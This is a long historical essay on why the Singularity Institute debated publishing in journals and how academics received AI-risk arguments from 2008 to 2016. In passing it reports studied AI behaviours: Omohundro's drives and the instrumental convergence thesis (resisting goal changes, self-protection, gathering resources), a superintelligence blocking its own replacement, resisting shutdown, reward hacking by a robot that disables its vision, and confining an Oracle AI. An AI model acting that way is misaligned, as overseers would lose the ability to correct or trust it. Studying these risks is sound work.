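Muehlhauser had read about four-fifths of the literature on machine ethics, the study of how to make machines behave ethically. He thought that on the most important questions it had not quite reached where Yudkowsky was by about 2001. He partly blamed the Institute, which after ten years had no papers in established peer-reviewed journals. Its researchers worked faster without writing for journals, but machine ethicists could hardly build on ideas that nobody had presented in their language or where they looked.

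He expected several benefits from journals. Donors knew the difference between a conference paper and a journal article, and would think better of an organisation that published in journals. The Institute's views would look less like those of a cult. Staff would spend less time on recurring questions, such as why not simply program an AI to maximise human happiness, if they could hand people a short article with references instead of dozens of interlinked blog posts. Able researchers who had never heard of Yudkowsky, or who had no time for work that had not passed peer review, might start to help. Finally, publication would invite criticism, including some that was correct.

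Donations and a better image depend on the journal's reputation. Answering fewer repeated questions and getting help from able researchers depend largely on clear writing, which the Institute could have published on its own website. Criticism is the benefit most closely tied to what reviewers do. When Muehlhauser recalled his argument in *Video Q&A with Singularity Institute Executive Director* in December 2011, he listed the other four reasons but not criticism.

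He advised finding a co-author with a publication record, reading hundreds of articles to absorb the style, and sending drafts to the philosophers whose work they discussed. He thought that philosophers get little attention and usually read anything that engages with their work. He admitted that he had never published in a philosophy journal, because he had hardly tried, and that he was passing on what published authors had told him.

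Yudkowsky was sceptical of journal publication. He asked readers whether they agreed that a paper would only let academics discuss an idea without losing face, and that somebody would then have to write a separate essay for anyone who wanted to understand it. Several readers disagreed, and one was baffled because Yudkowsky so often cited academic philosophers. Yudkowsky granted that Bostrom wrote clearly. A paper on informed preferences by the philosopher David Sobel had provoked him. He had opened it hoping to find something useful and given up after a couple of pages. He suggested ignoring whatever philosophers wrote for one another, since the Institute needed to reach only the general public and competent AGI researchers. Muehlhauser replied that AGI researchers read journals such as *Minds and Machines* and *IEEE Intelligent Systems*. If they did, publishing in those journals would help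 the Institute reach one of the two audiences Yudkowsky had chosen.

There was also a shortage of people. Yudkowsky thought that only he and Carl Shulman could write such papers, and he was busy with a book.

### Translating "Coherent Extrapolated Volition"

To show what a journal would require, Muehlhauser imagined that it was 2004 and that he and Yudkowsky were preparing Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) for submission. The paper proposes that an AI should follow people's better-informed wishes. Yudkowsky had not written it for a journal. It opens with a joke that the contents should stay current until late June, when he plans to have an unexpected insight, and it contains no citations.

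Yudkowsky introduces his main term, "volition", with an example in which one of two boxes contains a diamond. You choose box A because you guess that the diamond is there, but it is in box B. He uses "volition" for the sense in which you wanted box B all along. Muehlhauser objected that philosophers already had a precise vocabulary for this and a large literature on what a person would want if fully informed. A journal would expect an author to choose one version of that vocabulary and cite the people who used it. Muehlhauser went through several of the paper's terms in the same way.

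| Yudkowsky's term | What he meant by it | Muehlhauser's translation |
|---|---|---|
| Volition | What you want in the sense in which you want box B | Informed desire |
| Spread | Unpredictability or randomness in what you would want | Uncertainty |
| Muddle | Self-contradiction in what you would want | Inconsistency or incoherence |
| Extrapolation | Working out what you would want from what you are like now | Two separate concepts: correcting a mistake about means, and changing a person's ends |

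The last row is more than a change of words. In philosophers' terms, you wanted the diamond as an end and box A only as a means to it. Learning where the diamond is changes which box you choose but not your end. But Yudkowsky also wanted to extrapolate people who "were more the people we wished we were" and "had grown up farther together", and such people might have different ends. In one of his examples, Fred decides to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people. His real motive is hatred, though he believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to be free of it one day. With less hatred, Fred would be horrified by his plan, so Yudkowsky concludes that the killing is not part of Fred's volition.

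Muehlhauser thought that blending these two ideas without justification would definitely keep the paper out of mainstream journals. The distinction matters for judging the proposal. You have little to complain about if an AI gives you the box with the diamond in it, but if it acts on the wishes of an improved version of you, you can fairly ask why those wishes should count as yours.

Yudkowsky's paper has a partial answer, which the translation leaves out. He used the term "distance" for how hard it would be to explain your volition to your present self. You would agree about box B at once, so the distance is short. Fred's case is a medium distance, because he would need a lot of education and argument before the conclusion seemed obvious. Yudkowsky suspected that if people routinely modified their own minds, they would see Fred's later regret as much like that of someone who had picked the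 wrong box. He therefore treated the two cases as differing in degree. By Muehlhauser's account, Yudkowsky later agreed that the distinction was useful and said the paper had not gone into enough detail to need it.

The smaller translations are mostly accurate. Yudkowsky calls your volition "muddled" if you would refuse a banana when you had one and complain when you did not, and "inconsistent" works just as well. "Uncertainty" is slightly less exact for "spread", which also covers choices that depend on truly random events. Yudkowsky did have a use for the terms together. As spread, muddle and distance increased, he wanted an AI's authority to do something to fall much faster than its authority to prevent something. But he called the three quantities ad hoc and expected to replace them, so he could hardly have told a reviewer that the new words were necessary.

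Philosophers who write about fully informed desires are usually trying to explain what it is for something to be good for a person, whereas Yudkowsky wanted a procedure that programmers could build into a machine. A journal version of the paper would have had to explain this difference as well as adopt philosophers' vocabulary.

After Muehlhauser identified the proposal as an "idealized preference" theory, the LessWrong contributor Wei Dai looked up the term and found that some of his objections to Yudkowsky matched standard ones in the literature. He asked what Yudkowsky had added to the existing theories. Muehlhauser answered that he had meant only that the work was valuable in general, and that he did not know whether it overcame the standard problems. He had tried to read the paper several times and given up in confusion, partly because it blended two concepts. The exchange makes his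 claim that the academic field lagged behind Yudkowsky harder to accept, at least on this subject, because philosophers had apparently already found difficulties that the Institute's supporters were now rediscovering.

Muehlhauser eventually did much of the translation, though others had started before him. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition: A Meta-Level Approach to Machine Ethics* (Tarleton 2010) had presented the idea as an alternative to programming a machine with any particular moral theory. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (Muehlhauser and Helm 2012), a chapter for an academic volume, begins instead with desires about one's own desires, such as those of Mary, who wants cake but wishes she didn't. It then brings in "reflective equilibrium", the philosophers' term for the state a person reaches by adjusting particular judgements and general principles until they agree. It introduces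 Yudkowsky's proposal only after this, as one of a family that philosophers call "ideal preference" or "full information" theories, and cites seven works for the family.

The chapter also shows how translation invites criticism. Muehlhauser and Helm ask whose values an AI should extrapolate, by what method, and how far different people's values would converge, and they single out Yudkowsky's "grown up farther together" as especially vulnerable. They did not follow all of Muehlhauser's advice, since they kept the word "extrapolation" and used it for both better information and changed desires. They also coined the term "machine superoptimizer", but Muehlhauser's rules allowed a new term once the author had shown what was wrong with the old ones. They had first explained that people associate "intelligence" with honesty and other good qualities that a powerful machine might lack.

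### Why Muehlhauser changed his mind

In April 2011 Muehlhauser moved to the San Francisco Bay Area, where the Institute was based, and learned why its staff did not try harder to publish in journals. *Reasons for SIAI to not publish in mainstream journals*, which is only a few lines long, gives four reasons: website articles seemed to have had more readers and more effect than journal articles; journal articles required a lot of time, money and expertise; reviewers were biased and disliked novelty; and it was easier to influence academics who already had a reputation. When Muehlhauser listed the reasons again in December, he dropped the point about established academics and added that journals take between four months and two years to publish a paper.

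The claim about readers was probably true. One supporter of his view put the print run of a typical academic book at a few hundred copies, fewer than the views an average LessWrong post received. That is a reason to put papers online, but authors can do that and still send them to a journal. A reader pointed out that Bostrom's drafts, which Muehlhauser had given as an example of successful online writing, had presumably later appeared in print. Muehlhauser replied that many of Yudkowsky's papers had made a large impact without appearing in print, but he did not say on whom. Visitor counts don't show whether a reader was an AI professor or someone who already agreed with the Institute.

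Another reader asked how much extra work a journal required, since a serious article takes time wherever it appears. Muehlhauser answered in December that most of an author's time goes into a paper after the journal has accepted it, in dozens of hours of adjusting sentences when the important ideas are already on the page. In March he had described a different task, the "godawful slog" of finding and reading the existing literature. An author loses little by skipping the final adjustments, but without the reading may miss objections that somebody has already raised, as had happened with informed desires.

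When the subject came up again in June 2012, a critic of academic papers suggested that the Institute write well-organised blog posts with proper references instead. Muehlhauser replied that this was harder than it sounded, and that Yudkowsky in particular found such work very difficult. Muehlhauser argued that most of the work was in the scholarship and that publishing in a journal added fairly little to it, so somebody who had done the scholarship might as well submit the result.

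The same critic knew of a graduate student who had spent hundreds of hours over a year trying to get one paper published. Muehlhauser thought academics put up with this because their careers depended on their supervisors and on particular journals. The Institute's researchers could try another journal if one asked for thirty hours of pointless revisions. In December he had argued that journals were for people seeking tenure, the permanent post that academics compete for, and that the Institute had no such need. But by his later reasoning, people who don't need tenure can also publish with less work.

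Delay was a real problem, although posting a draft reduces the harm. Muehlhauser and Helm's chapter is one example. Someone suggested in February 2011 that Muehlhauser send the editors an abstract, and a preprint, the version circulated before publication, was available by the end of March 2012. In the meantime, LessWrong readers could comment on a draft, which Muehlhauser shared under the chapter's earlier title in his post *Draft of Muehlhauser & Helm, 'The Singularity and Machine Ethics'*. Delay matters more for reputation, because a draft does not give an organisation a peer-reviewed publication to point to. Several of the papers the Institute had been counting on for 2012 slipped into 2013.

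There is little evidence on whether reviewers were averse to strange ideas, because the Institute had submitted too few papers to establish a pattern of rejection. Muehlhauser said in 2012 that plenty of journals would probably publish the kind of paper the Institute wrote, though he thought one computing magazine might reject an article by him and Bostrom as too philosophical. His successes by then did not settle the question either, because they were chapters in a book about the singularity, whose reviewers were presumably used to the subject.

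That left the option of working through established academics, which Shulman was already doing. A reader asked why this didn't count as publishing in journals. Muehlhauser answered that Shulman usually appeared in the acknowledgements, and that it would count "in a sense" if he became a co-author. Ideas can spread widely under a professor's name, but an acknowledgement does very little for the reputation of the person thanked or of the Institute.

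### The argument over rigour

The December video answered readers' questions, including one about what the Institute would do about its perceived and actual lack of rigour. The questioner, posting as quartz, had written that essentially no academics believed the Institute was doing high-quality research. James Miller, an economist at Smith College, replied that he did. Another participant reported that David Chalmers considered the Institute's work on decision theory a major advance, but was frustrated that it had not done more to communicate it to academic philosophers. If this second-hand report is accurate, a philosopher who admired the work still saw the failure to publish as a problem.

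Muehlhauser replied that the Institute wanted to solve hard problems quickly, and offered the Polymath Project as a model. In January 2009 Timothy Gowers posted an unsolved mathematical problem on his blog and invited anyone to help. Over 37 days, 27 people wrote about 800 comments, and Gowers then announced that they had probably solved the problem and a harder one that contained it. Muehlhauser said a similar but slower process had followed when Yudkowsky posted open problems in decision theory on LessWrong. Readers proposed solutions, improved them, and continued at a workshop and on a mailing list.

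The example is good evidence that an online discussion can produce results, but weaker evidence that the Institute could do without journals. Gowers and another participant, Terence Tao, had both won the Fields Medal, so mathematicians had good reason to take their discussion seriously. They could also check each step of a proof. Much of the Institute's writing was informal philosophical argument, where it is harder to agree that a problem has been solved, and its writers had no comparable reputation.

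Muehlhauser did not want the Institute to publish less. He said the thinking was done for 30 to 40 papers that were "just waiting to be written", and he asked anyone who could write them to get in touch. Most would be working papers and blog posts. His one reservation concerned secrecy, since he did not want a textbook on Friendly AI to explain how to build a dangerous AI.

Readers were not satisfied, and one asked where the progress was if the Institute was solving the most important problems in mathematics, computer science and philosophy. The same reader thought that submitting Yudkowsky's draft on timeless decision theory to a journal would improve it, and that outsiders who saw so few documents might reasonably suspect that the work actually lacked rigour, not just that it appeared to. Muehlhauser said he "couldn't agree more", and suspected that many people rejected the Institute really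 because it had published too little research. Outsiders could not test his claim about the unwritten papers, because the evidence for them was in the heads of the staff.

One reader pointed out that if the Institute's best work was too dangerous to publish, the Institute could not show the evidence that would make people take it seriously. Another suggested that it be strictly rigorous in whatever it could safely publish, so that outsiders would have some reason to trust the work it withheld. Muehlhauser doubted that most of the work was dangerous, and if he was right, secrecy could explain only a small part of the gap.

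### Three functions of peer review

In June 2012 the critic who had proposed well-referenced blog posts argued more generally against using academic papers to discuss Friendly AI. The critic said that papers took months to appear, cost $30 or more to read, and reached few readers. Reviewers rejected good work and missed errors, and because they usually knew who the author was, they could favour prestigious universities. The community's main ideas had come from conversations and mailing lists, and even science fiction had contributed more than papers had. Blogs were also much faster. Yudkowsky had answered Karnofsky's long critique of the Institute at length in about three weeks.

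Muehlhauser agreed that papers were a poor place for discussion and said nobody used them for that. The day before, he had talked about Friendly AI for three hours with Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano and Anna Salamon, and they had covered more than a twenty-page paper could. Several academics added that their fields worked similarly. Researchers talk, circulate drafts and give presentations, then publish a paper so that everyone has a fixed version to refer to. Much of the dispute arose because the two sides expected different things from a paper. Peer review serves three purposes, and the Institute needed some of them more than others.

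One job of peer review is to check for errors. A reader of the April 2011 post argued that a "revise and resubmit", in which a journal returns a paper with detailed criticisms, usually turns a pretty good paper into a really good one. Reviewers also stop authors from making unreasonable claims or misrepresenting the people they disagree with. Muehlhauser found some of the comments on his two chapters useless and ignored them, but he said others significantly improved the papers.

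Work can be checked without a journal. A standard example in these arguments was Grigori Perelman's proof of the Poincaré conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. He posted it online in 2002 and 2003, and experts examined it there. But he was already a respected mathematician, and one LessWrong reader wondered whether anybody would have noticed the same proof from a stranger. Wei Dai's objections to Yudkowsky show that blog readers can find real weaknesses too. Such readers may not know the literature, though, and a reviewer who did could have named the objections and their authors immediately.

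The second purpose of peer review is to signal quality to people who cannot judge the work themselves. Muehlhauser observed that famous scientists receive several supposed unifications of quantum theory and relativity every month, and that they can usefully sort these by asking whether the author bothered to pass peer review. The Institute needed this signal of quality more than anything else. A reader commenting on the April post quoted a critical essay, which said that many believers in the singularity seemed uninterested in writing for peer-reviewed journals and compared their work to "cargo cult science", Richard Feynman's name for research that imitates science without its substance.

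Publication lends credibility only because journals reject some work. An experimental psychologist who joined the 2012 discussion called academia's resistance to unconventional ideas more a feature than a bug, because it keeps cranks out. Muehlhauser complained that reviewers disliked strange ideas, but the credibility he hoped the Institute would gain from publishing depended on the same selectiveness. The critic suspected that people who dismissed the Institute for its lack of peer review had other reasons and would still dismiss it after it published. Muehlhauser said he had evidence to the contrary but was not free to share it.

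A third purpose of journal publication is to make work easy to cite. A contributor to the 2012 discussion expected academics to prefer citing a journal article to citing a website, and another thought that once an idea had entered the academic literature, it could survive there without further help. Work can be cited without peer review, however. A doctoral dissertation at Rutgers, which had one of the leading philosophy departments, listed three inspirations: John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty*, John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice*, and Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI*, which no journal had published. But this case is unusual, because the doctoral student had evidently taken to the ideas. Another reader noted that Yudkowsky's two chapters in an academic book edited by Bostrom had already been cited more than his much older online introduction to Bayesian reasoning. The works are on different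 subjects, so format may not fully explain the difference.

*Why Papers?*, a post on a machine-learning blog, points out that universities judge younger academics largely by how many papers they produce and older ones by how often others cite them. The Institute's staff could ignore these measures, but the researchers they hoped to attract had careers that depended on them. A young lecturer who spent a year answering a series of blog posts would have little to show a hiring committee. The post also argues that papers allow a fairer, anonymous review, which a discussion forum cannot offer. Such review helps unknown authors only if the reviewers do not know whose work they are reading, and the LessWrong critic complained that most journals told them.

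By June 2012 Muehlhauser had a narrower aim for writing papers. He wanted certain people to find the Institute credible enough to read and engage with, and did not care what the average academic thought of it. He believed many of the people he wanted to reach would overlook the lack of a famous university affiliation if the argument was clear and cited related work. He also expected papers to save staff from explaining everything in person, force them to write more carefully, and prove that they could do serious research. He noted that he had not thought to list producing original research among these purposes.

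He had some evidence from asking prominent people who worked on the risk of human extinction how they had come to it. Many named either Yudkowsky's two chapters or "Astronomical Waste", Bostrom's paper on how much is lost if humanity never reaches its potential. Among them, he said, were Nick Beckstead, then a doctoral student in philosophy at Rutgers, and Jason Matheny. Like MIRI's later enquiries about the Harry Potter story, his questions missed readers who were unmoved. The answers also don't show that peer review made the difference. One person who had become more interested through Bostrom's papers said their prestige had helped, but that it mattered more that they were clear, rigorous and self-contained.

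The narrower aim is easier to defend than either of the 2011 positions because it requires only a few good papers and the right readers. It also suited the mathematical work that MIRI turned to in 2013. In the conversation published by Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser said that Christiano had just presented the latest version of the result from the November 2012 workshop at Harvard and was writing it up for a journal.

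## What was published and how it was received

In 2011, Muehlhauser complained that the Singularity Institute had nothing in an established peer-reviewed journal. Two of the main arguments for AI risk were already in print by then, one in conference proceedings and the other in an edited book. Most of the journal articles came out from 2012 onwards.

### Two works from 2008

Stephen Omohundro, an AI researcher with his own company, argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that a harmless goal can lead a machine to do harm. He reasoned that a system with almost any goal would try to improve itself, because a better version would achieve more of the goal. It would resist changes to its goal, since a system with a different goal would stop pursuing the present one. It would also protect itself and gather resources. Omohundro called these tendencies "drives", meaning that they would appear unless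 designers deliberately counteracted them. He presented the paper at a workshop of the first conference on AGI. Mark Waser replied the same year that intelligent behaviour tends towards ethics, so highly capable systems are less likely to be a threat. That may hold for agents that need one another's cooperation, but it is less clear why it would hold for a machine that does not need others.

The other early work was Yudkowsky's chapter *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, an Oxford University Press volume that Bostrom edited with Milan Ćirković. The chapter argues that the greatest danger of AI is that people decide too early that they understand it. Yudkowsky observed that making a star out of hydrogen is also hard, but astronomers do not have a bad reputation for failing at it, because they never claimed they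 could. When he circulated the draft, he called it "the new standard introductory material on Friendly AI" and asked people to stop linking to his older document.

Russell and Norvig discussed both works in the December 2009 edition of their textbook. The passage that Wikipedia quotes reports Yudkowsky's view that designers should build in friendliness from the start. Russell and Norvig took up the argument within two years, although no journal had published it. Norvig's contact with the Institute through the Singularity Summit may have helped.

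### Chalmers and his 26 commentators

Chalmers was already one of the best-known philosophers of mind when he published his 59-page article on the singularity in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* in 2010. He claimed no new ideas but aimed to set out the argument in numbered premises, so that anyone who rejected the conclusion would have to say which premise was false.

Awret (2012), in *Introduction*, recalls that he and Chalmers agreed at a party after a consciousness conference in Tucson to organise a symposium on the article. The journal received enough commentaries to fill two special issues in 2012. In his reply, Chalmers counted nine academic philosophers and eight AI researchers among the contributors, and sorted the 26 articles roughly by attitude. About four called a singularity likely, another eleven or so were sympathetic, three were mildly sceptical, and about seven rejected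 the idea outright.

These numbers do not show what academics in general thought, because Awret invited many of the contributors, and some of them, including Bostrom, Kurzweil and the Singularity Institute's Carl Shulman, had been writing about the subject for years. Ned Block and Paul Churchland, two eminent philosophers listed in an early announcement, did not contribute. The symposium is better evidence of engagement with Chalmers's argument, though by his account only three of the seven outright sceptics dealt with his premises in detail.

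One of the three, the AI researcher Drew McDermott, pointed out that a series of improvements can go on for ever and still approach a limit. If the first gain in intelligence is 1 and each later gain is half the one before, the total is 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, which never passes 2. Chalmers replied that he had defined each gain as at least some fixed amount δ, so the total after *n* steps is at least *n*δ and grows without limit. This answers the formal objection but leaves open whether each generation of machines could achieve another gain of that size, and Chalmers agreed that a critic could question this. Igor Aleksander, another AI researcher, did question it, arguing, in Awret's summary, that greater intelligence may bring diminishing returns in the ability to design.

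Selmer Bringsjord used the theory of computation to argue that no chain of improvements could lead from ordinary AI to superintelligence, because ordinary computers can never create a machine of a higher computational class. Chalmers replied that superintelligence does not require a higher class. If human minds belong to the ordinary class, then so do those of mice, apes and Einstein, and nobody has shown that people are near the top of that class.

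Hanson objected that the conclusion was too weak to matter, because intelligence was already growing by other means. Average IQ scores, for instance, rise by about three points a decade. Chalmers calculated that this would add 90 points in three centuries, far less than the difference between a mouse and a person.

Dennett (2012), in *The mystery of David Chalmers*, praised the article as "an exercise of sweet reasonableness" but wrote mainly about consciousness. He thought our dependence on the internet was a more urgent subject than the singularity. McDermott put environmental catastrophe and nuclear war first. Chalmers answered that even a 1 per cent chance of a singularity within a century would justify having a hundred people think hard about it, leaving thousands for the internet and millions for the environment.

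Only three of the 26 articles dealt mainly with how to make the outcome good. Ben Goertzel, an AGI researcher, proposed an "AI Nanny", a mildly superhuman system that would watch over humanity and delay anything more powerful. Hanson suggested binding contracts between people and machines, and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy examined ways to confine an AI. The symposium therefore did much more to get academics arguing about whether superintelligence was possible than to interest them in safety research.

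### Articles and collections, 2012 to 2015

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) was the most important journal article by the advocates themselves. It defends the "orthogonality thesis", that how intelligent an agent is puts almost no limit on what it ultimately wants, so there is no reason to expect a very intelligent machine to be kind. It also defends the "instrumental convergence thesis", that agents with very different final goals will share some intermediate ones, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources. This second thesis restates much of Omohundro's argument in terms that philosophers use. The paper appeared in a special issue of *Minds and Machines*, immediately before an article by Hubert Dreyfus, the best-known philosophical critic of AI (Müller, 2012, *Theory and Philosophy of AI*, contents page).

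Later that year the same journal published *Thinking inside the box*, by Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom, all of FHI. They studied an "Oracle AI", which acts on the world only by answering questions and so resembles the "tool" that Karnofsky had recommended in May. They found that even this narrow design would be hard to control.

*Singularity Hypotheses* (Springer, 2012), edited by Amnon Eden and three colleagues, included chapters by both advocates and opponents. Yudkowsky wrote a chapter on Friendly AI, and Muehlhauser co-wrote two others. Among the opponents, Bringsjord and two co-authors called belief in the singularity a matter of faith. The editors also printed comments on the chapters. Vincent Müller, who had edited the *Minds and Machines* issue, later cited these comments as an example of "vitriolic exchanges" in an otherwise respectable publication.

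A third collection appeared as a special issue of the *Journal of Experimental & Theoretical Artificial Intelligence*. Müller's introduction, *Risks of general artificial intelligence* (2014), describes the reviewing in unusual detail. An Oxford conference in December 2012 received 39 submissions and accepted 11 after double-blind review, in which neither authors nor reviewers know each other's names. Nine papers, including one from an invited speaker, then passed a further check by the editor. Some were critical of the advocates' side. Armstrong and two co-authors tested five famous predictions about AI, including Kurzweil's and Omohundro's, and found them poor, especially the optimistic ones.

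Müller belonged to FHI by then, but he was candid about the subject's weakness. He considered "singularity" more or less discredited as an academic term, except in the debate around Chalmers, and none of his contributors used it for the future of AI. He warned that work on a machine nobody has yet designed could come to look "more like theological speculation than like science". Proposals for making a superintelligence friendly or confining it assumed that it would be an agent with goals, and he doubted that anything could have goals without being able to feel pleasure and pain. If it could feel them, people would owe it moral consideration. Yudkowsky had remarked that one should not generalise about all possible minds, and Müller used this against anyone who wanted to say much about superintelligence.

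Kaj Sotala, formerly of MIRI, and Yampolskiy reviewed the existing proposals for responding to catastrophic AGI risk. MIRI published their survey as a report in 2013, with more than 250 references, after many LessWrong readers had commented on drafts. *Physica Scripta* received the journal version, *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015), in April 2014 and accepted it that November. Because *Physica Scripta* is a physics journal and labelled the article an "invited comment", its acceptance is little evidence of what AI specialists thought.

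### *Superintelligence*

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (Oxford University Press, 2014) brought these arguments together at book length, including both theses of his 2012 article. Bostrom thought people would probably get only one chance to make superintelligence safe, because an unfriendly one would prevent anyone from replacing it or changing its preferences. He considered superintelligence somewhat likely to arrive this century but did not claim that a breakthrough was near, so showing only that it was decades away would not have refuted him.

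Both business leaders and academics read the book. Thorn's five-page review, *Nick Bostrom* (2015), appeared in *Minds and Machines* within a year. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, reviewed the book for *Artificial Intelligence*, one of the field's main journals. Davis doubted that intelligence is a single quantity that can grow without limit. He also doubted that a large gain in intelligence would bring a correspondingly large gain in power. He thought Bostrom had exaggerated the difficulty of giving a machine acceptable morals, and suggested naming some admirable people who are now dead and telling the machine to do nothing they would seriously have disapproved of.

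Davis's first two doubts challenge central parts of the case, and nobody could settle them by argument alone. His proposal about morals is weaker. A superintelligence could presumably work out what the dead would have disapproved of, but the orthogonality thesis implies that it need not care, and Davis does not explain how its designers would make it care.

Much other criticism was cruder. Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, collected descriptions of the concern as "pseudoscientific", "crypto-religious" and "Terminator-like fantasies". He was not neutral. He complained that many critics did not know the literature, and he compared some of them to people who deny climate change. But he also listed serious objections, such as the claim that nobody can do useful safety work yet.

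The book also prompted further research. The journal *Informatica* later devoted a special issue to superintelligence. In *Editors' Introduction to the Special Issue on "Superintelligence"*, Carey, Maas and colleagues describe four papers on strategy and three on research directions. Yampolskiy was one of the four editors, so the issue came partly from the advocates' own circle.

### *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*

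In June 2016 six researchers made a case for safety work that did not depend on superintelligence. Three of them worked at Google Brain, Google's deep-learning group, and the others at OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, wrote about "accidents", meaning unintended and harmful behaviour that results from the poor design of a machine-learning system. They illustrated five problems with an imaginary robot that cleans offices:

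- Negative side effects: the robot knocks over a vase because that lets it clean faster.
- Reward hacking: it switches off its own vision so that it finds no mess.
- Scalable oversight: it must learn which objects people want to keep, although it can't ask about each one.
- Safe exploration: it tries out mopping methods, but must never put a wet mop in an electrical socket.
- Distributional shift: habits it learned in an office turn out to be dangerous in a factory.

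For each problem, the paper suggests experiments and explains why simple remedies fail. To prevent side effects, for example, a designer might penalise a robot according to how much the room differs from its initial state, but the robot would then resist every change, including those that other people make. A better penalty compares the room with how it would have looked if the robot had done nothing. Even this has a problem, because a robot that suddenly does nothing while carrying a heavy box may cause an accident.

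Another idea is to penalise the robot's "empowerment", which measures how precisely it can control its surroundings. This measure doesn't capture the size of an effect. A button that cuts off electricity to a million homes counts for only one bit, because the robot can either press it or not.

Much of "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" came from the advocates' circle. Amodei and Steinhardt had debated MIRI's strategy with Yudkowsky in 2013, and Christiano had attended a MIRI workshop in 2012. The paper calls the problem of an AI that resists being switched off, which Yudkowsky had raised in that debate, "an interesting problem in its own right". The section on side effects cites a LessWrong post by Armstrong, and the paper was partly inspired by informal online writing by two of the six people who wrote the paper. A grant from FLI supported Christiano. The acknowledgements include Karnofsky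 and several people from FHI and MIRI, along with senior figures in machine learning such as Ilya Sutskever and Jeff Dean.

But Amodei and colleagues also distanced their paper from earlier arguments about catastrophe. They wrote that "one need not invoke these extreme scenarios" to discuss accidents, and that doing so could make the discussion needlessly speculative. They grouped Bostrom, FHI and MIRI under the heading "Futurist Community" and described MIRI's work as more philosophical than their own. In Google's announcement, *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, Olah (2016) called most earlier discussion "very hypothetical and speculative". A researcher could therefore work on any of the five problems without accepting the case for catastrophe, just as Gowers had been able to enjoy MIRI's logic.

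Resistance to that case continued. Conn (2016) watched four White House symposia on AI that summer and noted in *Transcript* how often researchers insisted that the talks cover only short-term issues. The five problems nevertheless remained influential. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) calls the work that set them out a "landmark paper", and *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) uses its list to introduce the subject.

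### Whether review came before acceptance

| Year | Work | Authors' affiliation | Venue | Kind of review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | Omohundro, on AI drives | Self-Aware Systems | First AGI conference, IOS Press | Workshop paper |
| 2008 | Yudkowsky, on AI and global risk | Singularity Institute | *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Oxford University Press | Edited volume |
| 2010 | Chalmers, on the singularity | Australian National University | *Journal of Consciousness Studies* | Journal |
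| 2012 | 26 responses to Chalmers | Various | *Journal of Consciousness Studies* | Invited and submitted commentaries |
| 2012 | Bostrom, on the two theses | FHI | *Minds and Machines* | Journal, special issue |
| 2012 | *Thinking inside the box* | FHI | *Minds and Machines* | Journal |
| 2012 | *Singularity Hypotheses* | Various | Springer | Edited volume with printed comments |
| 2014 | Nine papers edited by Müller | Various; editor at FHI | *Journal of Experimental & Theoretical Artificial Intelligence* | Journal, special issue; double-blind review for the conference |
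| 2014 | Bostrom's *Superintelligence* | FHI | Oxford University Press | University press |
| 2015 | Sotala and Yampolskiy, survey | MIRI; University of Louisville | *Physica Scripta* | Journal, invited |
| 2016 | Amodei and colleagues, on accidents | Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford, Berkeley | Posted online | Preprint, no journal |

Most of the reviewed work came before the subject grew. Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020), in *AI safety*, found a significant increase in research from 2015, and *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) dates the growth in publications from 2016. The timing is only weak evidence that reviewed papers made the subject respectable, since *AI Safety for Everyone* attributes part of the growth to the spread of deep learning. Both studies also cover much that has little to do with catastrophe, such as making a system's decisions explainable.

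These details suggest that journals were only part of how AI risk gained acceptance. The textbook came before the journal articles, and Chalmers was already well known when he published his. Müller edited two of the special issues, so the advocates' success with journals depended partly on one sympathetic philosopher. The 2016 paper, which did most to put safety problems in a form that machine-learning researchers could work on, appeared as a preprint. Its credibility came from its authors' employers and from the experiments it proposed.

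The journal articles mainly influenced the theory, supplying definitions and theses that the book then brought to many more readers. The preprint cites the book for its concerns about the long-term effects of powerful AI, but also as an example of the extreme scenarios that its own authors wanted to avoid. The book and the article were both still being cited years later, including in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio and colleagues.

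### What citation counts leave out

An undated online review, also titled *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and available by August 2025, lists 3,661 Google Scholar citations for the preprint. That is a large number for a paper not published in a journal, but most of the citations must date from years when the whole field was expanding, so the total is little evidence of the paper's standing in 2016. The review also says that the paper often leaves its problems open, with little guidance on how to solve them. This may have increased its citations, because open problems give other people something to publish on.

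A citation total also doesn't show who is citing whom. The cover page of a copy of Sotala and Yampolskiy's *Physica Scripta* survey, downloaded in late 2019, listed three recent citations. One was by Yampolskiy, and another was by James Babcock and colleagues. Babcock had already written a paper with Yampolskiy. Three citations are too few to generalise from, but in a small field, citations from authors and their collaborators can make up a large share of the total.

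A citation does not imply approval, either. Müller cited the Springer volume as an example of bad manners, and the 2016 preprint cited Bostrom partly to set his scenarios aside. Citation counts can also miss readers of an earlier version. Müller, for example, cited MIRI's 2013 report of the survey because the journal had not yet published the survey.

Some readers find a work indirectly or never cite it. Ten years after the workshop, a researcher at Utrecht University came across Omohundro's paper through an article on the news site Vox and disputed it in *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a post on the Responsible Intelligent Systems project blog. Serious academic engagement of this kind would not normally appear in a journal citation index.

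## Conferences, research centres and the 2015 open letter

Academics could read or review the advocates' papers without meeting them, but attending a conference took more commitment. The programmes and guest lists of the period therefore show who was willing to come and on what terms. Before 2015, leading AI researchers and the advocates seldom discussed AI risk at the same event. In January 2015 they did so at a conference in Puerto Rico, and within a week members of both groups had signed an open letter calling for research to make AI "robust and beneficial".

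### Meetings from 2006 to 2012

The Singularity Summit was the largest of the early events. In his chronology of the subject, Pueyo credits Thiel as well as Kurzweil with starting it. Because the summit covered future technology in general, eminent people could speak there without taking a position on AI risk. Its clearest academic result was indirect. It prompted Chalmers to write his article on the singularity.

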